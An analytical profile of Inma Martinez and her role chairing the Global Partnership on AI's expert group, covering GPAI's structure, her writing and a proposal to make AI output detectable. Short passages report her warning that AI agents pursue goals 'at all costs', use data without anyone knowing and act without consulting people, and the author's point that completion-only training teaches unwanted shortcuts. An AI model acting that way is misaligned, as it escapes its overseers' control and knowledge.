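# Inma Martinez on multistakeholder AI governance and the Global Partnership on AI

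## Inma Martinez's career and the body she joined in 2021

Inma Martinez is a technology entrepreneur and adviser who chaired the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG) of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body through which governments and outside experts work together on AI projects. Spain nominated her to the group in 2021, and at the end of 2022 she succeeded Joanna Shields, a technology executive and former British minister, as chair. Diplomats call rule-making or advice "multistakeholder" when companies, academics, unions and civil society take part alongside governments, unlike in a "multilateral" body, where only states have seats.

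Martinez's views on AI governance are of interest largely because she led the expert side of GPAI, an intergovernmental body, just as generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) reached the general public and the G7 governments began work on rules for it. GPAI's governing Council met in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later.

She came to the post from business. Most of what is online about her earlier life is promotional copy from speakers' agencies, so it counts as self-description unless another source confirms it.

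### From investment banking to the mobile internet

One such agency, Thinking Heads, says she started in finance at Goldman Sachs and then moved to the British telecommunications company Cable & Wireless as a global director. It says that in the early 2000s she was an entrepreneur in two mobile start-ups, Escape Velocity and Visual Radio, and that Nokia acquired both, but it gives no dates or prices for the sales. It also lists Nokia, HP, LG, Warner and Universal Music among the companies she advised.

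The boldest claim is about a recommender system, software that predicts from people's past behaviour what they will want next. According to Leading Minds' *Inma Martinez*, another agency page, she worked with teams at Cambridge University and Trinity College Dublin on "the first real-time AI recommendation system of the mobile Internet". The agency names no product, paper, patent or collaborator, and there is no known independent confirmation. INCIBE's *Inma Martínez*, an event biography on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, similarly credits her with pioneering "1:1 personalisation" for early mobile users. It also places her in the original teams behind WAP, the protocol that let the phones of that time load simplified web pages. The two accounts are compatible, and she may well have done work of this kind, but neither offers evidence that the system was the first.

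GPAI's profile, *Inma Martinez*, shares whole phrases with the Leading Minds page, including the one about her "previous careers in investment banking and telecommunications". The two texts almost certainly have a common origin, so the profile can't be treated as independent confirmation. Its claims are also more modest: it doesn't mention a recommender system or the two universities, and it describes her more loosely as one of the entrepreneurs behind the mobile internet, streaming and the connected car.

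These biographies are consistent on the general outline of her career, from banking to telecommunications and then to start-ups and consulting, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. The outline is also what matters for her later role, because Leading Minds describes her as Spain's nominated expert on the innovation and commercialisation of AI, and a commercial background was the relevant qualification for that. By the time of her nomination she had also written a book on the space industry, and her book on the car industry came out in June 2021.

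### Advising London and Madrid

Leading Minds says Martinez advised the British government's Trade & Investment agency, an innovation fund at the culture department, and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official powers. GPAI described her in the present tense as an appointed adviser to UK Trade & Investment, although the government had replaced that agency with a new trade department in 2016. The pages don't give dates for the appointments or describe any advice she gave.

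Martinez's part in Spain's AI advisory council is less well documented than the council itself. Leading Minds calls her a current member of the "A.I. Council Advisory Board" under the State Secretariat for AI at the economy ministry. This matches the Consejo Asesor de Inteligencia Artificial, or AI Advisory Council, which the economy minister, Nadia Calviño, created by an order of 8 July 2020. The dates of Martinez's membership are uncertain. The agency wrote its text when she already chaired the MEG, so after the end of 2022, and it places the council under the economy ministry. Spain moved its digital portfolio to a new ministry in November 2023, so the description probably dates from that year. GPAI's profile supports it only in general terms, by calling her an adviser to the ministry.

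BOE's *Orden ETD/670/2020* (2020), the founding order from Spain's official gazette, sets out the council's tasks. Members were to advise the ministry on proposing and carrying out the government's AI policy, comment on the national AI strategy and suggest changes for later versions, and help evaluate the effects of AI on industry, public administration and society. The minister chaired the council and appointed between ten and twenty experts to renewable two-year terms. They were unpaid, could not have a contract with the ministry when appointed, and wrote non-binding reports. The council began with 18 experts, and its first job was to help finish the national strategy, according to CIT UPC's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020), a Catalan university's notice about one of the experts.

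There seems to be no public record of any advice Martinez herself gave as a member of this council. In December 2023 the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that the council and a standing committee on digitalisation had jointly chosen the computer scientist Nuria Oliver for the board of Spain's new AI supervision agency. It is unknown whether Martinez was still a member by then or had any view on the choice. The founding order required the council's secretary to keep minutes but did not require anyone to publish them, so the lack of a public record does not show that she was inactive.

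Spain has since set up two more advisory bodies with confusingly similar names, and she belongs to neither. The first is the International Advisory Council on AI. Under BOE's *Orden TDF/619/2024* (2024), it has five to twelve members with one-year terms, an outside expert as chair instead of the minister, and a remit that includes Spain's position on AI ethics abroad. A May 2025 press release from the digital ministry, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), lists the full membership. The sociologist Manuel Castells chaired the eleven-person council, which included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the AI scholar Kate Crawford.

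The other dates from April 2026, when the AI supervision agency, AESIA, presented an "Ideas Lab" with an advisory committee. Its subjects for the first year are the dignity of women, disinformation, the safety of children and the labour market, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026). Martinez is not among the 27 members listed in *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026), published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, but several of her probable former colleagues are. According to the CVs published with the list, Francisco Herrera served on the 2020 council from 2021 to 2023, Amparo Alonso Betanzos served until 2025, and Asunción Gómez Pérez has been a member since 2020. The old council's membership evidently changed over time, which makes it even harder to guess when Martinez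 served.

### GPAI as she found it

GPAI began as a Canadian and French idea, which Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced around the 2018 G7 summit. It was initially called an International Panel on AI and was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Direction générale des Entreprises' *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a French government draft from the planning stage, already includes most of GPAI's later structure: a steering committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society, several working groups, a secretariat, and a yearly "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary". OECD (2026) dates the launch to 15 June 2020, with fourteen countries and the European Union as founders. Spain was not a founder but was due to join after the Council's first meeting, together with Brazil, the Netherlands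 and Poland, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. Martinez's nomination was therefore among the first that Spain made.

The Council was at the top. Only governments sat on it, and it made the final decisions on everything, including who could join. The experts were at the bottom, in four working groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, the Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialisation. Martinez worked in the last group and, according to her agency, led its project on AI in agriculture. Experts worked six to eight hours a month without pay and arranged their own travel funding, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021).

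GPAI's experts were unpaid and had only six hours a month, too little to produce much by themselves, so national institutes staffed the projects. GPAI first called these institutes Centres of Expertise and later Expert Support Centres. CEIMIA, in Montreal, supported the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups, and the centre at Inria, the French computing institute, supported the other two, including Martinez's, from Paris. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation on AI* records that a third centre opened later in Tokyo at NICT, a Japanese research institute. A small Secretariat at the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation in Paris, served the Council and the Steering Committee.

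The Steering Committee was where governments and experts sat together. When Martinez joined, it had five government seats and six for non-governmental members. The Tokyo meeting of November 2022 made the numbers equal. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) assigned three of the six government seats to the countries holding the current, previous and next chair of the Council, two to other governments, and one to an emerging or developing country. The other six seats went to the MEG chair and one person each from science, industry, civil society, the trade unions and international organisations. If anyone objected to a proposal, it needed a two-thirds majority. In a full committee of twelve that meant eight votes, so neither half could pass a disputed proposal without at least two votes from the other.

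This is also where her second title came from. The chairs of the Council and the MEG jointly chaired the Steering Committee, so she was its co-chair. The MEG had a single chair, so it is a mistake to call her co-chair of the MEG. The transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* shows that at a UN internet forum in Kyoto in October 2023, when Japan held the Council chair, she introduced herself as chair of the expert group and the Japanese official Yoichi Iida as co-chair of the Steering Committee. Her agency's label for GPAI, "the G7/OECD global agency", is also wrong. Under the 2022 terms, every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD, and it remained separate until the two merged their AI work in July 2024.

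Under those terms, a year's work went roughly as follows. The country next in line for the Council chair proposed themes, drawing on suggestions from the MEG, and ministers approved them at their annual meeting. The working groups then designed projects to fit the themes. The Steering Committee combined the projects into a work plan, consulting the relevant group about any changes the committee wanted. It then sent the plan for approval to the Executive Council, the working-level meeting of all member governments. A support centre helped carry out the projects, and at the end the MEG summarised the results in an annual report for the ministers. Experts could shape every stage, but governments had to approve both the themes and the plan before any work began.

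In 2021 members paid for the Secretariat mainly through voluntary contributions, or lent it staff. The 2022 terms replaced this with equal shares, due before the start of each year, and provided for a common pot of seed money for projects. Unless the Council made an exception, Slovenia owed as much as the United States. That made it harder for one rich member to buy influence over the Secretariat, though it presumably also limited the budget to what smaller members would accept. The first project money had come from France and Canada, according to Digital Watch's machine-written summary of a talk by Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat. The two founders also hosted the centres that carried out the early research.

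### Why governments gave it only an advisory role

GPAI could not make rules. Membership created no legal rights or obligations, and the partnership could not work on national defence. Its strongest sanction was to expel a government, by a two-thirds vote of ministers, for acting against the partnership's shared values. This seems like little power for a body founded by so many governments, but there were reasons for the limits.

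The most straightforward reason is that the principles already existed. In 2019 the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles for trustworthy AI, and GPAI's members signed up to those values on joining. A second set of principles would have duplicated or contradicted the first. Under its terms, GPAI was to focus on applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It was to produce reports, datasets and tools. GPAI gave this division of labour as its reason for putting the Secretariat at the OECD, where technical findings could feed directly into policy work.

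The influence of the climate panel, the IPCC, is also visible in GPAI's undertaking to assess the relevant scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which is nearly word for word the IPCC's mandate. Like GPAI, the IPCC does not tell governments what to do. Its authority comes from the standing of its scientists and from the fact that governments commissioned the assessment and have to receive it. The comparison somewhat overstates GPAI's similarity to the IPCC, because the IPCC reviews an enormous published literature with a settled method, whereas GPAI's groups mostly ran small projects of their own.

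Then there is the mixed membership, which I think explains more than the other two reasons.

GPAI's experts took part as individuals and represented no organisation or country. In practice the separation was slightly less clear. Martinez's biography presents her as the expert Spain nominated, and La Moncloa's CVs describe Ulises Cortés, a Barcelona professor on the 2026 Spanish committee, as a former expert for Mexico in GPAI's data governance group. People who speak only for themselves can give advice but have no mandate to commit a company, a union or a state, and few governments would let them vote on binding rules. Because GPAI's output bound nobody, governments could give experts half the seats on the Steering Committee. Joining was easy for the same reason. In 2021 a country needed only a letter from a minister or ambassador and an endorsement of the principles, with no treaty to ratify,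 before the Council voted on its application.

Nobody had to act on the experts' results. Under the French draft, participating countries were to commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Under the 2022 terms, ministers were to welcome and discuss the experts' reports, and issue their own recommendations when they saw fit. A MEG chair who wanted a government to act on a project had to persuade it to do so. Her best opportunities were in the Steering Committee, which she co-chaired, and at the annual summit, where the experts met alongside the ministers.

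## Her writing and talks on AI in industry and society

Martinez's longest piece of writing on AI is her 2021 book about the car industry. She argues that carmaking will become a services industry during the 2020s because cars are turning into what she calls "computers on wheels". According to the publisher's outline of the book, Apress' *The Future of the Automotive Industry* (2021), software first ran diagnostics inside the vehicle, then connected it to nearby machines over Bluetooth, and finally connected it to the internet over 5G, the fast mobile network that operators were building as she wrote.

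Connected cars collect data about the people in them. Martinez discusses how carmakers could use this data to personalise the drive, and how self-driving cars would affect the mining of personal data. Engineers also use AI to design cars, predict their efficiency and simulate how they will behave.

In *The future of the automotive industry*, Martínez (2021) raises the threat to carmakers' income in the chapter on electric cars, which has a section titled "Ctrl+Alt+Deleting Revenue Models" followed by one titled "Tesla: The Outlier". The usual reasoning in the industry is that electric cars have fewer parts to wear out, so manufacturers and dealers lose income from repairs and need to replace it by selling services.

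getAbstract's *The Future of the Automotive Industry*, a review from a company that summarises business books, rated the book 8 out of 10 and called it visionary. In the future that Martinez describes there, driverless electric cars let people enjoy the ride through safer and more sustainable cities. Bosch, one of her examples, wants car interiors to resemble a home full of smart devices, and works with Mercedes-Benz on cars that offer more comfort and need less driving. Her forecast depends on a condition, which is that brands work towards the collective good. That is a lot to ask of competing companies. She devotes a chapter to branding, with a section on "purpose" as the new value of the century, so she apparently expects reputation to supply the motive. It is doubtful that reputation alone would stop a carmaker from selling its drivers' data.

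The first chapter of *OK Computer* (Martínez, 2021) shows how she reasons. It begins with the mechanical engineers who built motor vehicles to replace horses and carriages. Electronic engineers then gradually electrified the car by solving one problem at a time, and computers later automated many of its functions. The car was therefore already a digitally optimised device before anyone programmed it to drive itself, which makes self-driving look like a late step in a long process. This is a sound account of how cars acquired their electronics, but it is weak evidence about driving, because making sense of a busy junction is a broader and less well-defined task than controlling fuel injection.

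A note to the same chapter contains a story about safety that fits her later views. Early seat belts often injured drivers and did more harm than good, until the engineer Nils Bohlin designed Volvo's three-point belt to fit the human body.

She had made a similar industrial argument about space in *La quinta revolución industrial* ("The Fifth Industrial Revolution"), which Deusto published in 2019 after she worked on projects with the European Space Agency, according to INCIBE. In the subtitle, which AI Speakers Agency gives in English, she predicts that the commercialisation of space will bring the biggest industrial expansion of the century.

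### Levels of driving automation

Engineers grade self-driving on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International publishes as J3016 and updated in 2021. At level 0 the human does all the driving. The car may still give warnings or intervene for a moment, so blind-spot detection, stability control and automatic emergency braking all count as level 0, as González explains in *Defining the 6 Levels of Self-Driving Autonomy*. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs no human to take over within the area and conditions it was designed for. *Self-driving vehicles*, in the Port of Barcelona's online magazine PierNext, defines level 5 as full automation in all environments, with no human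 attention.

One of the book's examples is BMW's stability control, which getAbstract dates to the 1980s and describes as an early case of a machine taking control in a critical situation. Stability control is still level 0 on the scale.

At the UN internet forum in Kyoto in October 2023, Martinez explained why governments had founded GPAI. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she said AI had advanced exponentially between 2015 and 2018, and gave as examples neural networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models), computer vision, drug development and "level 5 automation in cars". The last example is wrong, because no level 5 car existed in 2018 or when she spoke. Her book has a section on the levels of autonomy, so she presumably knew the scale and may have meant that companies were working towards level 5. The error still matters a little for her argument, because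 progress in automated driving in those years fell well short of what companies had promised.

In 2026, companies such as Waymo carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. These cars are level 4 because they operate only in areas the company has chosen and prepared, and level 5 remains a goal. They drive using onboard sensors, maps and computers, so 5G has mattered less to self-driving than a reader of Martinez's chapter "The 5G Car" might have expected.

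### Why she calls AI "alive"

By early 2023 Martinez had told IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's magazine, that industry generally understood AI better than governments did. Companies had worked with automation and optimisation for years, so they saw the benefits even when they struggled to implement the technology. Some officials gave her the impression that they had "just read a McKinsey report on their way up in the elevator". Others treated AI as one more piece of software, which she thought was a mistake because AI, a 60-year-old technology, kept evolving and was in that sense "alive".

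She bases this comparison on her own experience of meetings. It is a little unfair to governments, because she credits companies with understanding the uses they already have but expects governments to understand the technology as a whole. A factory manager may know how much a forecasting system saves and still know no more about language models than a minister does.

She used the same metaphor in May 2023, when she opened an online meeting on generative AI for GPAI's governments and experts. In her letter as chair in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), she repeats that "AI is a living thing" and adds that the experts must react swiftly to market changes. She evidently means that the field moves fast, and she does not suggest that AI systems have feelings or a will of their own.

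The metaphor is only half right as a contrast with ordinary software. Developers update ordinary software all the time, and a trained model generally stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it. A more important difference is that programmers write a conventional program's rules, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data, and even its makers can't fully predict what it will do. This difference supports her advice to officials better than the reason she gave.

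### People at the centre of design

Martinez talks about human-centred AI much as a product designer would. In Kyoto she said that AI was at last becoming a product and a service, and that it had to come with "human centricity by design" and service level agreements, in which a supplier promises a certain standard. She credited a fellow expert, whom she did not name, with the point that AI should already be safe when it reaches people, so that they don't have to make it safe themselves. Later in the session she spoke of a "century of human centricity", with people at the centre of everything that is built, and connected this with making AI equitable and accessible to all.

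The most concrete part of this is that manufacturers are responsible for making products safe before selling them. Cars are a natural model because nobody expects the buyer to fix the brakes.

The model is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A carmaker knows that people will drive its cars on roads, but the developer of a language model can't list everything people will do with it. According to GPAI, some government delegates raised this problem after the May meeting, asking whether systems like ChatGPT needed broader requirements because they adapt to so many contexts. Martinez herself also describes AI as something that never stops evolving. If she is right, a check before release is not enough, and someone has to repeat it after every significant change. In Kyoto she did not say who should do the checking, or how safe a product has to be before it goes on sale.

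She also said there was "much misunderstanding" of what AI brings to industry and society, and that people feared "being relegated to a secondary role" as workers and as humanity. She treated this as a reason for more research on employment and did not say how much she shared the fear.

### The harms in her 2023 letter

The November 2023 letter is her clearest statement of AI's harms. In it, she says that "traditional" AI continues to bring extraordinary progress, but that the rise of "advanced" AI has "exponentially increased" the technology's harmful effects. The harms she lists are algorithmic inequality, bias, poor inclusion of different cultures' values, misinformation on a huge scale, and the worsening mental health of young people on social platforms.

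The list doesn't fit the division well. Researchers had documented bias in AI systems long before ChatGPT. Social platforms use recommender systems to choose what young people see, and these are traditional AI, the kind of software Martinez says she helped to pioneer. Generative AI makes misinformation much cheaper to produce and may well worsen the other problems, but she offers no evidence of how much. Researchers also disagree about how much social media is to blame for young people's poor mental health.

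Martinez's letter makes one passing mention of loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. Near the end, she writes that the public blames the AI community for "developing something that could put the world on auto-destruction mode". She treats this as an image problem, alongside the complaint that governments react too slowly, and proposes that the AI community and governments prove their good intentions through concrete solutions. She doesn't say whether the accusation is justified.

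This omission was noticeable by then, because that same month governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain signed a declaration that included problems of control among the risks of advanced AI. Her letter introduced a report on a year of GPAI projects, which dealt mostly with subjects such as misinformation, public procurement and intellectual property, so it was not the obvious place for a view on whether AI might escape human control, but it does show which dangers she thought governments should hear about first.

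### Articles and talks since 2024

Martinez gave an interview in March 2024 about how AI changes the way public institutions serve citizens, according to the agency Champions Speakers. Most of her later appearances have been for business audiences. The most informative source from this period is her January 2025 guest article for another agency, Premium Speakers, in which she says considerably more about control.

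She warns that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, pursue a goal "at all costs", may use outside data sources "without anyone knowing", and tend to make decisions without consulting anybody. She also sees them as a step towards a general-purpose AI "capable of outsmarting us", and expects another big leap around 2030. She recommends that each company set up a hierarchy of restrictions and keep its agents under tight control until its safety protocols are ready.

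I think Martinez's warning is better than her explanation, which attributes the agents' single-mindedness to their being "generative". Producing text or images does not by itself make a system pursue goals. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and if the training rewards only completion, an agent can learn to complete them in ways nobody wanted. Her remedy also departs from her position in Kyoto that AI should already be safe when it arrives, because here she leaves the buyer to make it safe and asks nothing of the developer or of governments.

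She puts even more weight on data governance, calling it the one realm where businesses will be able to "control" that AI performs safely. She says a company should know where its data came from and check that it is true and has not been tampered with. She reasons that AI systems "hallucinate" or overfit because they treat their training data as true. Better data does help, but language models can also produce false statements after training on accurate text. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Perfect data also would not stop an agent from acting without permission, her first worry.

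The rest of the article is practical advice. Chatbots are good at friendly conversation but bad at dealing with customers who are frustrated or have just been hacked, so she would have psychologists work with the people who train them. She thinks AI-written marketing copy lacks finesse and risks infringing copyright, and prefers tools that help creative staff with ideas and repetitive tasks. For small and medium-sized companies she recommends small models such as IBM's Granite 3.0, which are cheaper, use less energy and can work with data that never leave the premises. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, and her low opinion of their writing is now more dated than her advice about keeping data in-house.

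Her later talks mostly continue in this direction. According to the programme of PostTrade 360°, she took part in a Stockholm session in September 2025 on how financial firms can fit AI into their older systems. *That's a Wrap on Season 5* (Rooth, 2025), written for the security company Abnormal, describes a webinar on criminal misuse of AI in which Martinez and the company's head of threat intelligence discussed how attackers get around chatbots' safeguards. Speakers Associates advertises a talk by her on which jobs AI will replace and which it will only change. A-Speakers offers her keynote "AI 2026: Reality vs. Hype", about telling real competitive assets from market noise.

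A-Speakers also credits her with the view that strong governance strengthens innovation rather than slowing it, because it gives businesses, governments and citizens confidence. The wording is the agency's, but the view is consistent with her own writing. It is plausible where distrust keeps customers away. However, governance does slow innovation where a rule makes a company test for longer or withdraw a product, and Martinez's own advice to hold AI agents back until the safety protocols are ready would slow it too.

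## Chairing GPAI's expert group, 2022 to 2024

As outgoing chair, Joanna Shields used her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 to ask governments to trust the experts, listen to them and turn their research into practical action. She also wanted more countries from the Global South to join GPAI, which then had 25 members. The experts' main recommendation was to work more closely with governments in 2023. They suggested that each government adopt one of the projects governments had already approved, by joining its steering group or helping to put its results into use.

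In Digital Watch's transcript of the Kyoto forum, Alan Paic of the Secretariat says GPAI had 29 members by October 2023. Only governments could admit new members, so Martinez can take little credit for the growth. She had more influence over how experts and governments worked together.

### Who the experts were

The group had 150 experts in 2023, and 33% of them were women. According to GPAI, 56% came from science (about 84 people), 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government institutions and 2% from trade unions (about three people). The Future of Work group had union officials from Sweden, Denmark and France. The Swedish and French unions represent graduate engineers and managers, while the Danish metalworkers' union represents mainly manual workers.

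The expert group was multistakeholder in that people from outside government took part, but most of its members were scientists. In Kyoto, Martinez presented this majority as a strength, and for technical questions it probably was. The imbalance matters more for a project on fair work, where the people affected know things that computer scientists don't. The Steering Committee was better balanced, but scientists were the majority in the working groups, which designed the projects.

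Governments also nominated many of the experts, although specialists could apply on their own. Martinez said the group had so many Europeans because of these nominations, since so many GPAI members were European. GPAI wanted more experts from poorer countries.

### A town hall on generative AI

Martinez's first important decision as chair followed a request from the United States. In her 2023 letter, she says US representatives encouraged her to depart from the planned work and quickly analyse the problems generative AI would cause. In January 2023, she called together the support centres and the working groups' co-chairs and proposed a town hall, which she describes as a start-up's way of discussing problems without hierarchy. It took place on 15 May.

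Martinez says the experts could react because she had a direct relationship with one of the member governments. GPAI planned its work a year at a time and apparently had no regular way to handle urgent requests, so a government whose officials didn't know the chair might have waited longer. Even with that contact, the meeting came five and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Martinez asked for a protocol that would let experts and governments meet more easily, and by November the Steering Committee and the Executive Council had approved a faster procedure for new projects.

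At the town hall, the experts recommended giving scientists and developers access to the resources they need to build AI, so that companies would not be the only ones developing it. Governments asked who would be liable at each stage of an AI system's life, how copyright and data protection applied, and how people could tell AI output from human work. In its annual report, GPAI summarised these questions but not the experts' answers, so it is hard to judge how useful the meeting was to the officials who attended.

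### The G7's call and the experts' reply

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and called on GPAI and the OECD to support their new work on advanced AI. GPAI describes the summit as "following up from" the town hall, which implies that the experts' meeting led to the leaders' decision.

The dates make this unlikely. Only four days separated the two meetings, and officials negotiate the text of a G7 communiqué over weeks. Two weeks before the town hall, the G7's digital ministers had already named GPAI in their 30 April declaration as a body for practical projects on generative AI.

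Japan's own account leads to the same conclusion. Martinez's Japanese co-chair, Yoichi Iida, said in Kyoto that Japan wanted GPAI's work to reinforce other international efforts and had put AI on the G7 agenda for that reason. The G7's working group then agreed to cooperate with GPAI, the OECD and UNESCO. Iida did not mention the town hall. Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI that year, which is enough to explain the call. The town hall may have helped the experts respond to it.

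The experts responded by comparing the G7's list of concerns with their existing projects. In Kyoto, Martinez showed a slide listing the concerns beside the matching projects. Proposals for sandboxes, where developers test AI under a regulator's supervision, and work on detecting AI output addressed different kinds of concern. She told the audience that the experts were already working on "absolutely all of the points". In a letter a month later, she was more cautious about what they had found in May, writing that they had projects under way for "some of them".

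A project matched to a concern in this way shares its subject but may not reduce the risk. The experts had chosen most of the projects before the G7 wrote its list. An Amazon Web Services policy official in the audience liked the slide and asked how the exercise would continue once organisations began to report against the Hiroshima principles. Martinez explained how GPAI starts and funds projects but didn't address the reporting.

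The number of results is also unclear. In her letter, Martinez says 18 solutions to the G7's ten areas of concern are "currently in our pipeline". Elsewhere in the same annual report, GPAI says the experts "delivered 18 projects" in 2023. These may be the same projects. The 2024 work plan lists 13 projects continuing from 2023, so if the 18 were all of that year's projects, at most five had finished. By "delivered", GPAI probably meant that each project produced something during the year, such as a report or a workshop.

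### The Montreal workshop and SAFE

Martinez's other new meeting was an innovation workshop in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023. CEIMIA had proposed one in earlier years without success, and she says she and the support centres "fought hard for it". Eighty people from 18 countries attended. They used the double diamond, a design method in which a team explores a problem broadly and settles on its most important part, then does the same with possible solutions. Participants rated the event 9 out of 10 on average.

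They made 44 proposals, mostly about education, safety, public awareness, standards and the assessment of AI systems. The organisers had planned two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change, but cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested. Climate was one of the four priorities governments had set for the experts, so the cancellation suggests how far ChatGPT had changed what people wanted to discuss.

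Five workshop projects appeared in the 2024 work plan:

- coordinating access to computing power
- a "GPAI Academy" to teach the public and specialists about AI
- auditing whether developers follow safety codes of conduct
- an online space for collaboration
- using AI against climate change, despite the cancelled track

The plan's new projects needed money beyond GPAI's basic funding, so the experts invited governments to adopt them. Shields had made much the same request a year earlier. Martinez had brought experts and governments together, but the experts still needed a government to volunteer the money.

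The town hall also led to a proposal for Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first project to span all four working groups. SAFE would assemble experts to cover aspects of generative AI that no group was handling, advise governments on request, and work with companies, start-ups and research labs. In November 2023 it was still waiting for the Council's approval and had no results. It is unclear what SAFE produced afterwards, and GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work only eight months later.

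### A proposal to make AI output detectable

The project Martinez cited most proudly came from the Responsible AI group, where Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led work on social media. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that, as a condition of releasing any new state-of-the-art model, its developer should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output and then offer the public a free tool for checking whether a given text or image came from it. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the co-authors.

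They had a precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while outside partners studied the risks. Detectors recognised its output with about 95% accuracy in texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI didn't repeat the staged process for GPT-3 or its successors. Knott and his co-authors wanted a law because they expected that some companies would never supply a detector voluntarily.

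Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) revised the argument that October for a journal article, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. They had first appealed to a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something, but now relied mainly on particular needs, such as a teacher's need to know what a student has learned. They also compared the rule to food labelling and extended it from state-of-the-art models to all general-purpose generative models intended for public use. I think the second version is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to accept a new universal right.

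#### How detection works

The simplest detectors look for statistical patterns typical of machine writing. These patterns fade as models improve, so Knott and colleagues expected reliable detection to require changes to the generator. This is also why they placed responsibility on the developer.

One such change is a watermark, which biases the model's choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermarking scheme in early 2023. In its simplest form, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured halves, and the model then chooses favoured words more often. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the split for each word and count the favoured ones.

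A human writer doesn't know the key, so they should use favoured words about half the time. In a human text of *T* words, the count will average *T*/2, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. For 200 words, that means 100, give or take 7. A 200-word text with 130 favoured words is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. Short messages are very hard to judge because the same proportion in a 20-word text is only 13 words, and chance alone produces at least that many about one time in eight.

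The developer can instead keep a private log of everything the model produces and search it the way a plagiarism checker searches published work. This copes better with paraphrasing, where someone uses another program to reword a text but keep its meaning. Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because the new words no longer follow the key. But the developer has to store everything the model generates for users, including private letters and business documents. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) covers watermarks, logs, pattern detection, metadata and marks in a text's structure, and describes the limitations of each.

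In January 2025 the project's members reported, in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, that a Google DeepMind watermark caught up to 95% of marked texts. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 95 AI essays and 9 human ones, so about one accusation in twelve will be false.

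Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem, because a user can remove the watermarking code and the developer has no log. Knott and colleagues accepted that enforcement would be harder for these models, but noted that most open models derive from a few well-known ones. By 2025 the group sided with critics of open models and wanted governments to restrict the spread of the most advanced generators. This is far more contentious than asking for a free detector, and it shows how much the original proposal depended on controlling who has the models.

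#### Did the proposal enter EU law?

In Kyoto, Martinez said the proposal had been presented in the European Parliament and was "being incorporated into the amendments to the AI Act". According to the transcript, she dated the amendments to February 2020, but the Commission didn't propose the Act until April 2021. She adds in her letter that some of the experts' work had gone into "Executive Orders and AI directives".

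The Act does contain a related duty. Under Article 50(2), in the EU AI Act's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers must mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty differs from the GPAI proposal in several ways:

| | GPAI experts' proposal, 2023 | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Developers of the underlying models | Providers of any AI system that generates content |
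| Before release | Developer demonstrates a working detector | No demonstration required |
| Public access | Free detection tool | No free tool mentioned |
| Standard | Reliable against current methods of evasion | Effective and reliable as far as technically feasible |

The law is broader than the proposal in one respect. Knott and colleagues wanted to leave out companies that merely build on another firm's model, but Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that many such companies have the duty without realising it. The law is weaker in most other respects. It lacks the proposal's central idea, that a developer without a working detector could not release its model.

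The experts' influence on the law is also doubtful. Parliament adopted amendments on transparency for generative models on 14 June 2023, before GPAI published the proposal in July. Knott and colleagues discussed those amendments and asked for an explicit requirement for a tested public detector. Parliament therefore can't have taken the idea from the published paper, although the experts may have spoken to its members earlier. Negotiators agreed the final text that December, which left time for the proposal to affect the wording. In their 2025 article, the project's members say the Act incorporated their argument, citing the word "detectable". The wording is similar, but other people were also calling for watermarks at the time. Martinez's claim is fair if she means that the law adopted a similar idea, but this evidence doesn't prove that GPAI was the source.

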